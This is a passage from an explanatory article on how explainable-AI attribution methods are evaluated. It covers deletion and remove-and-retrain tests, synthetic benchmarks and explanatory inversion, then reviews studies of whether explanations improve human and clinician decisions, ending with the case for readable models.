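Few of the measures have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones. The survey recommends using several measures and comparing each result with the result for a random explanation. It does not test how often the measures agree.

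### Deleting features in order of importance

The deletion test, also used to compare baselines for integrated gradients, removes features in order from the highest ranked to the lowest and checks how quickly the score falls. For the applicant with all three marks, we can use it to compare SHAP's ranking (with the empty file as baseline) with the ranking from removing one feature at a time.

| Facts deleted | SHAP: payment, debt, account | Removal: account, payment, debt |
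|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average after deletions | 0.43 | 0.50 |

SHAP has the lower average, so it does better overall. But the ranking that puts the new account first would score better on a test that stopped after one deletion.

The main flaw is that deletion, like LIME's sampling, creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on, so the score may fall even if the deleted features were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows this with artificial data in which only a quarter of the features were informative. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy should have held until 75% of the features were deleted, but it fell much earlier, so a completely wrong ranking scored better than it should have.

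### Retraining after deletion

The same paper proposes ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, researchers delete a share of the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with larger shares. Because the training and test pictures are altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels held information the remaining ones lack. On the artificial data, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until 75% of the features were gone.

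*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better than these three, and slightly better than the paper's own method. A possible reason given in the paper is that Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When the maps from the paper's own method were smoothed, they did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

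*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that ROAR favours blurry maps and finds the same bias in a variant called ROAD. Researchers developed ROAD after several studies criticised filling the deleted pixels with a fixed value; *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reviews these studies. The bias probably arises because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. The poor result for integrated gradients may therefore reflect how scattered its top pixels are more than whether they mattered.

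More seriously, ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose again that applicants have a new phone number exactly when they have a new account. If we delete the new account from every file and retrain, the new model can use the phone number instead without losing accuracy. ROAR would then count the new account as unimportant, although the lender's original formula uses it and ignores the phone number. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because every method needs new networks at every level of deletion (five for each combination in the 2018 paper).

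### Building the answer into the data

Researchers can avoid deletion by designing a task where they know what a successful model must use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The networks identify the shapes with about 99% accuracy, so the paper assumes that they use the shapes and scores each heat map against the shape's pixels. This assumption is reasonable but not exact, because a network might recognise a square by one corner, and a map that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower.

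Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify existing data sets so that the correct attribution is known. They report several deficiencies in heat maps and in two kinds of explanation for text. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, needs only to know that a feature matters more to one model than to another, and checks whether the attributions reflect this. Yang found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

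*AttributionLab* (2023) goes furthest by making both the network and the data fully synthetic. This removes the doubt about what the network uses, but according to the paper, its settings may look primitive beside real networks. Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor because the method may still fail on a larger network.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, generated tables from a formula that uses two of six features, trained three types of model, and compared the attributions with the known importance of each feature. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion (one-at-a-time removal) scored between 86 and 91. But the known importance comes from the formula, not from the trained models, so if a model had mistakenly learned to use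 a third feature, a correct explanation of that model would look wrong.

### Explanatory inversion

Their main question was whether an explanation follows the path from input to output or starts from the output and finds features to justify it. They call the second case explanatory inversion. They measure it with two quantities. Reliance, R, is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the model's output when that feature is perturbed. Faithfulness, F, is

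F = Σ aⱼ · |f(x) − f(x without j)| / Σ |aⱼ|

where aⱼ is the attribution of feature j. The inversion score combines them:

IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

A score of 0 is ideal. To provoke inversion, the researchers trained the model and then replaced a useless feature with a noisy copy of the correct answer. The model had learned to ignore this feature, so a good explanation should ignore it too. These are the results for SHAP on a random forest, in per cent.

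| Measure | Ordinary test data | With the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (lower is better) | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Inversion score (lower is better) | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Match with known importance (higher is better) | 88.6 | 83.3 |

The inversion score rose for every method and model tested, on tabular, image and text data. However, almost all of the rise in the table comes from the fall in faithfulness. If reliance had stayed at 8.7, the inversion score would still have reached 37.8. The experiment therefore shows that explanations got worse by this measure when a misleading feature appeared, but it provides little evidence that the output was shaping them.

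R and F are also questionable in themselves. If we remove the new account from the applicant's file, its attribution and the lender's score both fall by 0.2. The explanation is right, yet R counts this agreement as reliance on the output. The paper also contradicts itself about R, saying at one point that a higher value means less inversion. F has the blind spot that comes from removing features one at a time. For the applicant, F is 0.05 for the SHAP values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, but 0.2 for the misleading values of 0, 0 and 0.2, so the misleading values score higher. Finally, a feature that had no effect on a model's output may begin to affect it when the feature takes unfamiliar values, and an explanation would then be correct to give that feature some credit.

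The proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, makes small changes to the input that leave the prediction the same and shrinks the attributions that change most. It lowered SHAP's inversion score for the random forest from 24.0 to 14.1 on ordinary data. But it didn't make SHAP more resistant to the misleading feature, which raised the score by 14.6 points with the remedy and 14.2 without it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

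Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Testing whether it helps requires comparing people who see an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. A comparison with people who get no help can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment measured how often people chose correctly between two options. The paper reports effects in standard deviations.

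| People with predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to about one point. Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag excluded experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so these results don't show whether explanations help people understand a model.

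An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information they would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations improved their accuracy little because they added little to what people could already see in the text.

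Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, but the explanation step significantly increased their confidence. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, and everyone saw the explanation last, so some of the added confidence may come from considering the question a third time.

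*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Of 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations tuned to be persuasive. Persuasive explanations may therefore discourage people from correcting the AI, although this analysis was exploratory.

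### Doctors and biased models

The wolf-and-husky experiment with LIME suggested that explanations can expose a planted fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, that tested this on a task closer to medical practice. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Each saw two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the AI's predictions were systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

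| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one, and explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss. The confidence interval for this recovery is −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible, but the trial shows that explanations didn't come close to cancelling the harm. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

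Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, the median study had only ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. Several of those eight found little or no benefit:

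- Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.
- Forty-five emergency doctors used an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.
- Twenty-eight clinicians assessing breast cancer understood more complex explanations less well, and their diagnostic agreement fell.

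Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two studies, made matters worse in two, and had mixed or null effects in the others. In one of the studies where they made matters worse, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately made it misclassify. Both studies where explanations helped used ones designed to make clinicians reconsider, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. Simply showing the reasons for a prediction may therefore be the wrong way to make people question it.

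Asking doctors whether an explanation helped is an unreliable way to measure its effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. The AI's suggestion with an explanation listing the important features influenced the doses no more than the suggestion alone. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

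### The case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user usually can't tell which. Rudin also rejects the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the features are meaningful facts such as age or income. On this view, nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model does as well.

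One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Both are right only about two-thirds of the time, so their similar accuracy may just mean that rearrest is hard to predict from such data, rather than that simple models are always as accurate as complex ones.

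A 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that adds up a readable curve for each feature and a few readable charts for pairs of features. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the one who died the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest. Doctors could see from the curves that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, and could correct this dangerous fault. The model had learned this pattern because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care.

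Such results don't carry over easily to photographs or text, because a single pixel has no meaning and no short formula can be used to recognise a dog. For images, Rudin proposes building the explanation into the network, for example by having it compare parts of a picture with examples from its training data. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model of this kind with ten clinicians, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images.

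| What the clinicians saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Images only | 23.5 days |
| Images and the model's estimates | 15.7 days |
| Images, estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |

The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but building an explanation into a model does not guarantee that it will help users.

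A readable model also leaves some questions about a single decision unanswered. The lender's formula fits on one line, but a refused applicant who receives it still has to work out which changes would reverse the decision, and the EU's highest court does not accept a formula alone as an explanation. With a readable model, however, the lender can work out those changes exactly and anyone can check them.

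Dembinsky and colleagues report that several researchers recommend training a readable model alongside the black box and comparing their performance. This is sensible for a lender whose files contain a few dozen meaningful facts. If the two predict about equally well, the black box has little advantage to make up for explanations that nobody can fully verify. If the black box is clearly better, the lender knows how many more wrong decisions the simpler model would make and can weigh them against the benefit of being able to check its reasons.
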